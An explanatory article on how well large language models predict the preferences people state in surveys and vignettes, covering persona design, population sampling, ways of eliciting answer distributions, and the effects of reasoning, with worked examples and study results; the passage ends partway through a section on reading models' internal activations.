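# How well language models predict the preferences people state about described situations

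## What is being predicted

Large language models, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. In preference prediction, a researcher describes a person and a situation to one of these models and asks what that person would say they prefer. The researcher then compares the model's answer with the answers real people gave to the same question in a survey or experiment.

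The first proposals appeared within half a year of each other. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) re-ran classic laboratory experiments with simulated participants. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 answer political surveys as Americans whose descriptions it was given. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) ran economics experiments on simulated subjects.

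### Stated and revealed preferences

Studies nearly always have the model predict a stated preference, which is what a person says they would choose, want or approve. Economists distinguish this from revealed preference, which an observer infers from what a person does or buys. Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 as a way to study demand from purchases alone.

The preferences people state can differ from the choices they make. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, give the example of people who say relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one. Part of the gap arises because people's answers lean towards ideals, intentions and whatever is socially desirable, as *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes, while their behaviour has to fit their circumstances.

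Behaviour is not necessarily a more accurate measure of preferences than what people say. A person who thinks life is priceless may still leave their seat belt unfastened. Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that economists who estimate the value of a longer life from the wages in dangerous jobs are studying the unusual people who accept such jobs. Both measures have faults, and a model can match one without matching the other. If 70 per cent of a sample say they would buy a product and the model predicts 70 per cent, the prediction is correct, regardless of how many later buy it.

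### Described situations

Researchers give the model the situation as text, so it can be almost anything they could put in a questionnaire. The simplest form is a survey item, such as the question in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, about how far people agree that vaccines are safe. A vignette is a very short story with a judgement to make at the end. Other studies ask people to choose between two options. Abdel Haq and colleagues, for example, showed people two invented life stories, each several paragraphs long, and asked which life they would rather have. Researchers can also write several versions of one scenario that differ in a single detail and see how the answers change.

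A vignette that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1986 shows how such text becomes a prompt, which is the input that a user gives to a model. They asked Canadians about a shop that raised the price of snow shovels after a storm, and about 82 per cent called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put a description of a person in front of the question. Shortened and slightly reworded, one of their prompts comes to this:

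> You are a libertarian. A hardware store sells snow shovels for $15. After a heavy snowstorm, it raises the price to $20. Is this (1) very unfair, (2) unfair, (3) acceptable or (4) completely fair?

The opening sentence is the persona, the description of a person that the researcher puts into the prompt. Replacing "libertarian" with "socialist" changes the imagined respondent but leaves the situation at the shop the same. Replacing $20 with $100 changes the situation that the same respondent faces.

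### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Argyle and colleagues give the example "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" makes "bananas" more likely than "home". A persona such as "You are a libertarian" works in the same way, by shifting the probabilities of everything that comes after it, including the digits 1 to 4 at the end of the shovel question.

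The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of human writing. A model at this stage continues text and may not pick an option when the prompt offers a choice. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples of requests with good responses, and often also on people's ratings of its output, until it follows requests and behaves as an assistant.

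That second stage makes the shovel prompt usable, but it also pulls the model away from imitating human text and towards responses that raters like. Aher and colleagues suspected that this kind of training was why most of their simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium, which few real people know.

### Why the output might track preferences, and why it might not

Neither stage of training aims to predict what people prefer, but a model might still have some success because its training text contains information about people. Horton and colleagues describe two sources of this information. One is published social science, including theories and the results of surveys and experiments. The other is everyday writing, in which people haggle, review what they bought and discuss job offers.

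Abdel Haq and colleagues test whether estimates from a language model's choices are statistically related to estimates from people's choices and, at the limit, whether the two coincide. They leave aside whether the model understands anything. Sceptics hold that a model has learned how people write about choices but not how they weigh them. Emily Bender and her co-authors gave this view its slogan in 2021 when they called language models "stochastic parrots". According to Abdel Haq and colleagues, such a model, asked to choose between two lives, would pick whichever description sounded more positive. It would still get the easy cases right, since any model that has learned English will rank winning the lottery above being assaulted. Quantities are a better test because it should fail on them, for example on how much income people would give up for another year of life.

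A model may also predict correctly because its training data included the published results. A model trained on the 82 per cent figure can reproduce it even if it can't predict answers to a new vignette. Abdel Haq and colleagues guarded against this by collecting the model's choices before anyone had published the human results. Horton and colleagues instead changed the vignette from shovels after a storm to bread before a holiday, and ran it in ten other languages.

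Economists also object that the training text records what people say, not what they do. Horton and colleagues reply that the internet also holds records of purchases and plenty of frank discussion of how to negotiate. The objection is much weaker for stated preferences, because these are also things people say. A narrower objection still applies, because people who write in public are not a representative sample of any population, and what they post may differ from the answers they would give on a confidential form.

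### Four targets

The claim that a model "predicts preferences" can mean several things. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, catalogue the checks that researchers run, and these range from the direction and size of experimental effects to individual answers and whole distributions. Four targets need separate names:

- An answer distribution is the share of a group that gives each possible answer to a question.
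- One person's answer is what a particular respondent said.
- A trade-off is the rate at which people give up one attribute for another, for example pay for a shorter commute. Researchers estimate it from many choices between options whose attributes vary.
- A treatment effect is the average difference in answers between people who saw one version of a situation and people who saw another.

Success at one of these does not imply success at another. Suppose that ten people judge the $20 shovel, and six call the price unfair while four call it fair. One simulation also returns six "unfair" and four "fair", but it returns "unfair" for all four people who said "fair", and "fair" for four of the six who said "unfair". It matches the distribution exactly but gets only two people right. Another simulation returns "unfair" for everybody. It gets six people right, but its distribution is wrong because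 it contains no "fair" answers.

Suppose a second group judges a price of $40, and 70 per cent of them object, compared with 60 per cent of the first group. The treatment effect is ten percentage points. A simulation that predicts 80 and 90 per cent gets the effect exactly right, even though both distributions are off by twenty points. A simulation that predicts 60 per cent for both groups gets the first distribution right and the second off by only ten points, but it predicts no effect.

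A model can also predict nearly all of a person's choices while misjudging the trade-offs behind them. For example, a person might give up at most $5,000 a year for a commute half an hour shorter, while the model's choices imply a limit of $10,000. If both are offered a job with the shorter commute and lower pay, both will accept when the pay cut is under $5,000 and decline when it is over $10,000. A questionnaire with few offers between those amounts will show almost perfect agreement, even though the model's limit is twice the person's.

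In real data, accuracy about individuals can improve while the predicted distribution gets worse, or the reverse. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports one example of each for the model Qwen3-235B. On a question about immigration, a fuller profile of each respondent raised accuracy about individuals. But the model already predicted the answer "quite good" too often, and with fuller profiles it did so even more, which moved the predicted distribution further from the true one. On a question about media, more profile detail improved the distribution but lowered accuracy about individuals.

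Prompt wording can have the same result. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, presented respondents' profiles as formal survey records instead of casual descriptions. On a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, this made Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, agree more with individual respondents but match the distribution of their answers less closely. The other two models in the study did not show this combination.

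A model can predict the correct distribution of answers to every question and still miss which answers tend to go together in one person. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, built a generator with no language model that draws each answer separately in proportion to the human shares, so it reproduces every distribution but not these combinations. They looked for the real people whose nearest generated counterpart was furthest away, and compared that distance with the distance between real people. A score of 1 means that the generated respondents are as close as a second human sample would be. On the US part of the World Values Survey, the generator scored 1.16, and six language models did worse, at 1.20 to 1.28.

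In the study of paired life stories, Abdel Haq and colleagues found that letting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reason before it chose raised the correlation between its choices and those of a random respondent from 0.33 to 0.36, but made the trade-offs implied by its choices less accurate. The income values it implicitly placed on a longer life and on hardship at work were within 50 per cent of the human values without reasoning, but off by 50 to 150 per cent with it. On treatment effects, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* led by Ashwini Ashokkumar in which GPT-4 was often good at ranking the effects of different messages but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

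### Who wants the predictions

Which of these failures matters depends on the user. Pollsters mostly need distributions of answers. Surveys have become more expensive, and fewer people respond to them. *Aplaud* (2026) lists YouGov and Kantar among the firms that now offer synthetic survey responses. Gallup sees a use for simulation in pre-testing survey questions and promises never to present simulated responses as human. The Pew Research Center tested digital twins, which are models prompted or trained with one real person's earlier answers to predict that person's further answers. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

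Market researchers want to know which product people would choose and what they would give up to get it. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), simulated consumers rate how likely they would be to buy a proposed product. Social scientists more often want to estimate treatment effects. They can first run a planned experiment on a model, at trivial cost, to find confusing wording or choose the most promising of several designs. They then recruit real participants for the final version.

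When a patient has lost the capacity to decide, clinicians need to know what that patient would have chosen. Relatives are usually supposed to choose as the patient would have, but they are often wrong about what that is. Annette Rid and David Wendler had proposed predicting the patient's choice from survey data on people with similar demographic characteristics. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) later proposed using a language model trained on material by or about the patient instead.

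They had not completed a detailed prototype two years later. Other researchers had built a similar system with somewhat different machine-learning methods. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent for that system, which is similar to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Researchers cannot check a prediction of this kind with the patient it concerns, so they test the method on people who can still answer, by asking them which treatment they would want in a hypothetical illness.

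## Describing the person to the model

### Personas from election surveys

Argyle and colleagues made their personas from the records of real people, mainly respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of Americans around presidential elections. For each respondent, they put up to ten recorded facts, such as race, age, party, ideology and church attendance, into a first-person template. The resulting backstory might begin, "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican."

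The researchers simulated a vote by ending the backstory with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and comparing the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two candidates' names. They counted the more likely name as the vote. It matched the respondent's own report 85 per cent of the time for 2012, 87 per cent for 2016 and 89 per cent for 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model can't have memorised the 2020 result. For independents who leaned towards neither party, agreement was only 53 to 62 per cent, not much better than chance.

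The researchers made two other comparisons. In one, GPT-3 listed four words that a given partisan would use to describe each party. Human judges thought people had written 61.2 per cent of these lists, compared with 61.7 per cent of the lists that people had written. In the other, GPT-3 received eleven of a respondent's answers, laid out as an interview, and supplied the twelfth. The researchers then measured how strongly pairs of answers were associated, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the results with real data. The average difference was 0.03, though some pairs differed by as much as 0.24.

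Argyle and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 contains many distributions of opinion and that a persona selects among them, a property they called "algorithmic fidelity". They argued that researchers studying US politics could use "silicon samples" to explore hypotheses before paying for human respondents. They did not expect the model to match particular individuals.

They also tried leaving facts out of the backstory. Party predicted the vote better than ideology did. With both removed, the other eight facts together still predicted it better than any single fact did. Including the respondent's state or interest in politics slightly lowered accuracy.

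### How much a persona can explain

Votes are unusually easy to predict, because a strong Republican will almost certainly vote Republican. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression on ten datasets of people's ratings of texts, such as how toxic a tweet was or how polite an email was. The recorded facts about the raters, which were mostly demographic but included attitudes and habits in some datasets, explained between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the variation in ratings. Facts of the same kinds explained 72 per cent of the variation in votes in the 2012 presidential election.

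Some of the remaining variation came from the texts, since nearly everybody finds some tweets worse than others. But between 25 and 70 per cent of it could not be explained by the text or by anything recorded about the rater.

Hu and Collier then put the facts about each rater into prompts for GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of the time, which improved the predictions only a little. Personas helped most where raters disagreed often but only slightly, as with scores of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. In those cases, a persona only has to move the prediction by a point.

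Another test used 21 ANES questions and 600 respondents. The models explained more of the variation in people's answers on questions where a regression on the facts about them also explained more. Tulu 2, one of the best models, explained about 81 per cent as much variation as the regression, although only the regression had been fitted to the human answers. When the regression explained less than a tenth of the variation, the models often explained none of it.

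A newer model may use the same facts better. The regression is also a weak benchmark because it ignores how facts combine. But no model can work out from "female, 54, Ohio" how one 54-year-old woman in Ohio differs from another. If researchers already have some human answers, they can run the regression first to see whether a demographic persona has much chance of working.

### From no description to an interview transcript

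One way to overcome this limit is to tell the model more about the person. The table shows how each kind of persona would describe an invented respondent, a 54-year-old woman in Ohio.

| Kind of persona | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| No description | Only the question and the answer options |
| One fact | "You are female." |
| Demographic list | "Sex: female. Age: 54. State: Ohio. Education: high school. Religion: Catholic." |
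| First-person backstory | "I grew up outside Toledo, where my father worked at the glass plant. I had my first child at 22 and went back to work when she started school…" |
| Summary of behaviour or earlier answers | "She compares prices, buys in bulk and rarely tries new brands. She is probably careful with money." |
| Full survey history | Her answers to several hundred earlier questions, with the questions |
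| Interview transcript | Everything she said when an interviewer asked about her life |

Researchers use a prompt with no description of the person mainly as a baseline. Aher and colleagues added only a title, such as Mr, Ms or Mx, and a surname for each participant.

Demographic lists are easy to compile because surveys already record these facts. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, gave three models lists for 100 people from the World Values Survey that included sex, education, decade of birth and religion. The models' answers to questions on gender, politics and religion were only slightly more accurate than random guesses. For example, one man born in the 1970s, with a mid-level education, had agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. A model reasoning as him strongly disagreed and explained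 that he valued education equally for both "despite past societal norms".

A backstory can be a list turned into sentences, like the ones from the ANES, or a life story several paragraphs long. For a summary, a model first reads a person's records and writes a profile from them. Some personas combine different kinds of information. In *LLM Agents Predicting the Valuation of Goods*, Enriquez, Kazinnik and Nguyen (2024) planned to give models each person's characteristics and the values that person had put on other goods.

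Researchers use full histories and transcripts mostly to build digital twins. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the answers of 2,058 people to more than 500 questions for this purpose in *Twin-2K-500*, and Joon Sung Park and colleagues have used interview transcripts. Such material is expensive to collect and raises privacy problems, so most simulations of whole populations use less detailed descriptions.

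### Drawing a sample that matches a population

A simulated sample also needs the right mix of people. For a vote V and backstories B, the predicted share is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where P(V | B) is the probability that a person with backstory B votes that way, P(B) is the share of such people in the population, and the sum runs over all backstories. If a third of voters are rural and 60 per cent of them vote Republican, while 45 per cent of the others do, the total is 50 per cent. A simulation in which half the voters are rural would give 52.5 per cent, even with every conditional probability right.

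Without outside data, a model gets P(B), the mix of people, badly wrong. When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 supply one missing fact about each respondent, it made 97 per cent of them white and 76 per cent of them male. The real figures were 80 and 48 per cent. It gave almost nobody a graduate degree, though a fifth of the respondents had one. The researchers therefore took P(B) from the ANES and used the model only to estimate P(V | B), how each kind of person votes. This method, which they called silicon sampling, corrects the mix of people but not the model's errors in estimating P(V | B).

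Researchers without survey records can describe people using census data. Published census tables often give each attribute separately, such as the share of people in each age group or income band. Drawing attributes one at a time from these tables produces some impossible people, such as children who are retired. To avoid this, researchers need the joint distribution, which gives the share of people with each combination of attributes.

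Life stories pose a different difficulty, because nobody knows the demographics of an invented narrator. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with about 35,000 stories. A model reads each story and answers demographic questions as the narrator, which yields probabilities instead of fixed labels. A story that gets 0.9 for "woman" and 0.6 for "aged 18 to 24" scores 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, for women aged 18 to 24, and the platform picks the stories with the highest scores. For small samples, it can also fill a quota for each group, using each story at most once.

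### Personas that a model invents

It is tempting to have a model write the personas as well, since that costs almost nothing and produces plausible detail. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what this does to the results. They generated about a million personas with six open models, in four tiers:

- The first tier contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from the Census Bureau's joint distribution, with no invention by a model.
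- In the second, a model added facts such as income, education and occupation, chosen from fixed categories.
- In the third, it also added subjective details in its own words, such as political affiliation and hobbies.
- In the fourth, it wrote a free description around the census facts.

Researchers simulated the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 with 1,000 personas per state. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the personas based only on census data came closest to the real 2024 result. Each time the model added detail to the personas, the simulated electorate moved further left, until every state voted Democratic. The same shift appeared in the 2016 and 2020 simulations, even though those results were presumably in the training data. It also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them, so the descriptions themselves are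 biased.

The drift went beyond elections. Personas with more invented content tended to choose a more expensive, greener car over a cheaper one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the preferences shifted but not how far they were from real people's preferences.

The invented descriptions were also too cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely missing. Li and colleagues think this helps explain the skewed answers, but they did not test it, for example by adding hardship to the same personas. A simpler contributing cause may be that the model creates too many Democrats. From the third tier on, it can choose a persona's politics, which largely determines how that persona votes in the simulation.

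The direction of the drift depends on the model. Yi-34B, a Chinese chat model, leaned strongly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election.

### What richer description adds for groups

The stories in *Anamnesis* are also invented by a model, yet they improved predictions. Base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning, write them by continuing answers to real interview questions about people's lives. Yu, Suh and colleagues tested the stories on three Pew surveys, matching the simulated people to real respondents by demographics. Llama 3.1 8B came closer to the real answer distributions when given life stories than when given demographic lists. On biomedical and food issues, its distance from the human answers was about 0.15 with stories and 0.24 to 0.26 with lists, where 0 is a perfect match. These results come from a single small model, and the platform's developers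 ran the test themselves.

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, with less encouraging results, in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys, and then predict how demographic groups, each defined by one attribute such as being male, had answered five target surveys. They represented each group with thirty personas and averaged the resulting predictions. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the predicted distribution to match the actual one.

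Across the five surveys, personas from outside sources rarely gave a lower error than a single fact such as "You are Male". On the General Social Survey, the error was 15.1 per cent with a single fact and 16.9 per cent with no description. Personas from film reviews also had an error of 16.9 per cent, those from shopping histories 16.3 per cent, and those from other surveys 16.7 to 19.2 per cent. Personas that Claude invented for each group had an error of 16.0 per cent.

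One cause was that some personas were put in the wrong groups. Claude had to guess each person's demographics from their records, so a woman's film reviews could become the persona of a man. Errors fell when Lee and colleagues used the true demographics to assign the personas. For personas built from one Pew survey, the error on the General Social Survey dropped from 18.4 to 15.9 per cent, still slightly worse than with the single fact. On another Pew survey, it dropped from 19.5 to 17.2 per cent, slightly better than the 17.8 per cent with the single fact. Giving Claude the true demographics while it wrote the personas had mixed results, partly because the profiles then tended to focus on demographics and include less about interests and habits.

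Earlier answers to the same survey helped more. Lee and colleagues built personas from each respondent's true demographics and some of their answers to the General Social Survey, then predicted their remaining answers. These personas beat the single fact once they drew on at least 40 per cent of the questions, and they did best with 80 per cent. In three runs at 80 per cent, the error was 11.1, 13.9 and 15.3 per cent, against 13.1, 14.7 and 16.9 per cent for the single fact. Small groups gained the most. Even so, the improvement was at most two percentage points, and the method requires most of the survey to have been run already.

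*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), by economists at Stanford, reports a similar result for willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up a good such as Facebook. Rich context beyond demographics made the predictions significantly more accurate. Changing the prompting strategy or the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, made only a marginal difference. Accuracy still varied between goods and between demographic groups.

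Demographics may be enough to predict a population's median preference. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo decided whether to give up Facebook for a sum of money, using personas that matched the socio-demographics of about 12,000 Americans surveyed between 2016 and 2024. The model's median valuations did not differ significantly from the human ones. The model may have memorised the human results for 2016 and 2017, which had been public since 2019, but that would not explain the results for later years.

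## Asking for the answer and reading it out

### Role-play and forecast prompts

After writing the persona, the researcher has to decide what to ask. A role-play prompt, such as the snow-shovel prompt that began "You are a libertarian", tells the model to answer as the person described.

A forecast prompt asks the model to estimate how such people would answer:

> After a snowstorm, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20. Out of 100 American libertarians, how many would call this (1) very unfair, (2) unfair, (3) acceptable and (4) completely fair?

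The role-play prompt yields one answer, sometimes with a reason. To estimate a distribution, the researcher needs many answers or the probabilities the model assigns to each option. The forecast prompt yields all four shares in a single reply, but separate forecasts for two questions don't show which answers the same person tends to give. To find that out, the researcher can ask the same role-played persona both questions.

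Forecast prompts also work for individuals. A model asked "How likely is this woman to call the price unfair?" gives a probability, whereas a model told to role-play the same woman answers "unfair" or "acceptable".

### Four ways to get a distribution

Researchers obtain answer distributions in four main ways. The table applies each of them to the shovel question, with invented results in per cent.

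| Method | Very unfair | Unfair | Acceptable | Completely fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 4 | 85 | 10 |
| Repeated sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Stated distribution | 8 | 20 | 42 | 30 |
| One answer from each of 100 personas | 2 | 13 | 66 | 19 |

To use token probabilities, the researcher gives the model the role-play prompt and looks up the probability that each digit from 1 to 4 comes next. Suppose these probabilities are 0.008, 0.032, 0.68 and 0.08. They add up to 0.8 rather than 1 because the model also gives some probability to other openings, such as "As a libertarian". Dividing each by 0.8 gives the first row.

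In repeated sampling, the researcher runs the same prompt many times and counts the answers. If the model replies with only a digit and the temperature is 1, the counts approach the token probabilities. A lower temperature makes likely answers more common. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises "acceptable" from 85 to 98 per cent.

A stated distribution is the model's reply, in words or numbers, to the forecast prompt. For the last row, the researcher writes 100 libertarian personas that differ in traits such as age, sex and income, and collects one role-play answer from each. The spread of these answers comes mainly from differences between the personas, so it depends on how strongly the model reacts to those differences.

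### Which method comes closest to real answers

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) come closest to directly comparing role-play with forecasting in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told models to simulate a group, such as Democrats, and obtained the distribution of the group's answers in three ways. They had the model state what share of the group would give each answer, had it write thirty answers in a row as if drawing them from the group, or read its token probabilities. The questions came from US and international opinion surveys and from a new survey about which books people would read.

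The table shows the average error, again as the percentage of answers that would have to move to another option.

| Model | Stated shares | Thirty answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.9 | 27.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.4 | 32.8 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.1 | 31.8 | 45.5 |

Token probabilities did worse than predicting an equal share for every option, which would have given an error of 36.3 per cent. They put nearly all the weight on one or two options. Flattening them with a temperature correction cut GPT-4's error to 27.3 per cent but hardly helped Llama 3.

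Asking a model to state the shares does better than counting thirty of its answers partly because thirty is a small sample. Even thirty random draws from the true distribution would be off by 11.5 per cent on average. Meister and colleagues also didn't test taking one answer from each of many personas, which is how most researchers build simulated samples. Their results favour asking for shares when a researcher needs only the shares, at least with models of that generation.

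A simpler test supports the same conclusion. The researchers told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to the heads and tails tokens were far from those given in the prompt. The models came much closer when they stated the probabilities or generated a sequence of thirty flips.

The shares a model states resemble one person's guess about other people's opinions. On the US opinion and book questions, people's guesses had an error of 25.0 per cent, compared with 20.4 per cent for GPT-4's. Meister and colleagues didn't find this reassuring, because nobody would base social science on people's guesses about one another.

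Token probabilities can also mislead with instruction-tuned models, which may begin a reply with "Sure" or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most likely option letter at the start of the reply with the answer the model then wrote. On 414 questions about public issues, the two differed 66.2 per cent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Refusals caused much, but not all, of the mismatch.

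Even a formatting example could distort the first token. When the prompt included a sample question with "C" as its answer, the largest Llama 2 model favoured "C" as its first token on about 85 per cent of the real questions. Its written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first tokens when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers were more stable under other changes to the prompt as well, except in a model whose first tokens and written answers usually agreed. Larger models had fewer mismatches between the two, so the problem may be smaller today. Researchers can easily check for it by reading some of the replies.

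Repeated sampling tends to give too little variety. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave models the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had filled in a 68-item questionnaire about work. They sent 30 of the profiles to each of 31 models twenty times and measured the spread of the answers by entropy, which is 0 when all answers are the same and 1.61 when five answers are equally common. The median was 0.32 for the repeated answers and 1.36 for the answers of real employees. The eleven facts in a profile are too few to justify such certainty about a person's answers, even though a real person asked twenty times would also repeat themselves.

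The same study tested "decision models", which several providers began to offer in September and October 2026. These models return a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing text, and they can do this for dozens of questions in one request. Their probabilities predicted individual answers better than the repeated answers of ordinary models did. But all fourteen did worse than a forecast that gave everyone the answer frequencies of other employees.

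A researcher who wants a simulated person must still turn each set of probabilities into one answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried rounding the average, taking the most likely answer, and drawing one at random from the probabilities. Random draws brought the distribution of answers to each question much closer to the human one. But they also weakened the match with human correlations between questions, by more than half in seven models, because each answer was drawn independently of the simulated person's other answers.

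OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is available both as an ordinary model and as a decision model. The two versions matched the human distributions about equally well. On the pattern of correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, the ordinary version scored 0.57 and the decision version 0.34 with rounded answers. This may be because an ordinary model writes all 68 answers in one text, so later answers can depend on earlier ones. But the prompts differed too, and the researchers could not confirm that both versions ran the same underlying model.

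### Turning free text into ratings

Models do particularly badly when they have to choose a number on a rating scale. Semantic similarity rating avoids this by letting the model react in its own words. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, by researchers at the consultancy PyMC Labs and at Colgate-Palmolive, describes the method for a five-point scale of how likely someone is to buy a product:

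1. The model receives a persona and a picture or description of the product. It answers briefly in free text, for example, "I'd probably buy it if the price stays low."
2. A second model, called an embedding model, converts the reply into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The embedding model does the same for five anchor sentences, one per scale point, which run from "very unlikely to buy" to "very likely to buy".
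4. The program calculates the cosine similarity between the reply and each anchor. This is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction.
5. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from each one and divides the results by their sum, which gives a probability for each scale point.

If s₁ to s₅ are the similarities and s_min is the lowest, the probability of scale point r is

p(r) = (s_r − s_min) / Σ (s_j − s_min)

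where the sum runs over all five points. Suppose the similarities are 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.74. Subtracting 0.62 leaves 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.12, which add up to 0.40. The probabilities are therefore 0, 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent. Without the subtraction, they would all be close to 20 per cent, because even opposite statements about buying a product have similar vectors.

The lowest-scoring point always gets a probability of zero. To reduce this effect, the researchers repeated the calculation with six sets of anchors and averaged the results. They then averaged over all personas to get the distribution for the product.

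Semantic similarity rating was tested on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses in all. Most people chose 4 or 5, but GPT-4o nearly always chose 3 when asked for a number directly. The similarity between its distributions and the human ones was 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. It rose to 0.72 when GPT-4o converted its own free-text answers into numbers, and to 0.88 with semantic similarity rating.

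The method reached 90 per cent of human test-retest reliability, which the researchers estimated without surveying anyone twice. They split each survey's respondents into two random halves, calculated each product's average rating in both, and correlated the averages across the 57 products. They did this 2,000 times to estimate how well one group of people predicts another. The correlation between the model's averages and the human ones was 0.72, which is 90 per cent of the correlation between the human halves.

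The 90 per cent figure therefore describes how well the model ranked products by average appeal. It doesn't measure how many individual answers the model predicted correctly, or whether anyone would buy the products. The researchers also adjusted the anchor sentences by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, so the method may do less well on new ones. On a different question, about how relevant each product was, the method reached 82 per cent, compared with 91 per cent when the model rated its own text.

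Semantic similarity rating isn't always better at ranking. When GPT-4o was given only a text description of each product, direct ratings reached 90 per cent and semantic similarity rating 83 per cent. The direct ratings still had the wrong distribution, with a similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.84 for semantic similarity rating.

A realistic distribution is also easier to get than a correct ranking, because people gave most of the products similar ratings. When the researchers left out all personal details, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash became positive about nearly every product. Its similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but its ranking score fell from 91 to 16 per cent.

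### Reasoning before answering

The evidence is mixed on whether letting a model reason before answering improves preference prediction, though it usually helps with mathematics. Yu and colleagues found that models given demographic lists did little better than guessing on the World Values Survey, and that asking three models to think step by step made no consistent difference to their accuracy.

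They then had the models consider opposing views. For each fact about a person, such as sex or religion, the model wrote five claims about the survey question and summarised where they agreed and conflicted. It then reasoned from all the summaries to an answer. This made the answers more varied but not reliably more accurate. On questions about gender, accuracy rose from 33 to 40 per cent for Llama 4 and fell from 40 to 30 per cent for GPT-4o mini. The method brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one than direct prompts did in only five of nine combinations of model and topic.

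For half of the questions, the claims all supported the same side, whatever the person's demographics. For example, the claims always supported the right of governments to film public places. When the claims conflicted, the models had trouble identifying which ones would convince the person.

In a test with newer models, reasoning made the predictions worse. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an unpublished 2010 experiment in which 52 Koreans chose between brands of instant noodles under twelve promotions. Averaged over ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation with human responses was 0.76 without a reasoning prompt. It fell to 0.72 when the models reasoned freely and 0.69 when they followed a set structure. Moon and colleagues suggest that a written justification commits the model to one answer and so reduces variety, though they didn't test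 this.

The sample was small and included only people in their twenties. Reasoning can also help on one measure and hurt on another, as it did when GPT-5.4 chose between life stories. Researchers who have some human answers can test both kinds of prompt against those answers.

### Reading the model's internal activations

All of these methods use the model's output. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) instead estimated votes from the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a persona. They call this mechanistic forecasting.

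A language model processes text in layers. Part of each layer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the model's running representation of the text:

update = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Training fixes the vectors v, while the weights m depend on the prompt. Some vectors make a particular party's name more likely in the output. If a persona gives these vectors large weights, the model has linked that persona to the party, even if the party's name never becomes the most likely next word.

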